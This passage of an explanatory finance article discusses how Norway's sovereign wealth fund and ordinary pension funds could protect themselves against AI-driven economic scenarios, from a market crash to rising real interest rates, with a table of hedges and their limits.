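In his August speech, Tangen described a worse crash, in which an AI bubble bursts during a trade war and shares lose 80%, the fall he assumes for a depression like that of the 1930s. The fund would then be worth less than 10,000 billion kroner, and the rule would allow the government to spend about 290 billion a year instead of 579 billion. The difference is as much as Norway spends on defence and running its hospitals. He thinks a crisis that lasted a decade would be the real test, because politicians would be tempted to spend more than the rule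 allows.

In 1904 Norway set up a State Reserve Fund for national disasters and invested it in British, French and German government bonds, then considered the safest assets in the world. The First World War followed, and the state closed the fund in 1925 after its value fell steeply.

### What a pension fund can insure against

An ordinary pension fund has less room for error than Norway's sovereign wealth fund, because it owes its members specific sums every month. It can still protect itself against several of the ways AI might change the economy.

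| What happens | What would help | Where it falls short |
|---|---|---|
| AI disappoints and shares crash | Government bonds | They lost value in Norway's other three scenarios. |
| AI makes listed companies far more profitable | A broad index of shares | OpenAI and some other developers aren't listed, and governments may tax the gains. |
| Real interest rates jump | Inflation-linked bonds that mature when pensions fall due | Their price drops, so a fund that has to sell early loses money. |
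| Medicine greatly lengthens lives | Insurance against pensioners living longer | An insurer could fail if all its customers did so at once. |
| A government freezes or seizes foreign savings | Assets spread over many countries | It doesn't help if the pensioners' own government takes the money. |
| AI takes control, or kills everyone | Nothing | |

The third row matters most to a fund that has promised fixed pensions. If thirty-year yields rose by 2.3 points, the bonds in the earlier example would lose half their value, but the fund would also need to set aside only half as much for pensions due in thirty years. The fund could still pay everyone as long as the government repaid its debt.

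A pension linked to prices might leave people feeling poor in a fast-growing economy. After fifteen years of 30% annual growth, average income would be about 51 times what it is now, but the pension would buy only what it buys today. A fund that also owned shares could pay more if companies passed some of the growth on to shareholders.

Trustees can ignore the last row when they choose investments, because every portfolio does equally badly in that scenario. It affects only how much to save. A worker can reasonably cut her own contributions a little because of it, as in the savings table. If an employer cut contributions for its staff for the same reason, it would keep the savings, and its pensioners would be short of money in the futures where they were alive and needed the income.
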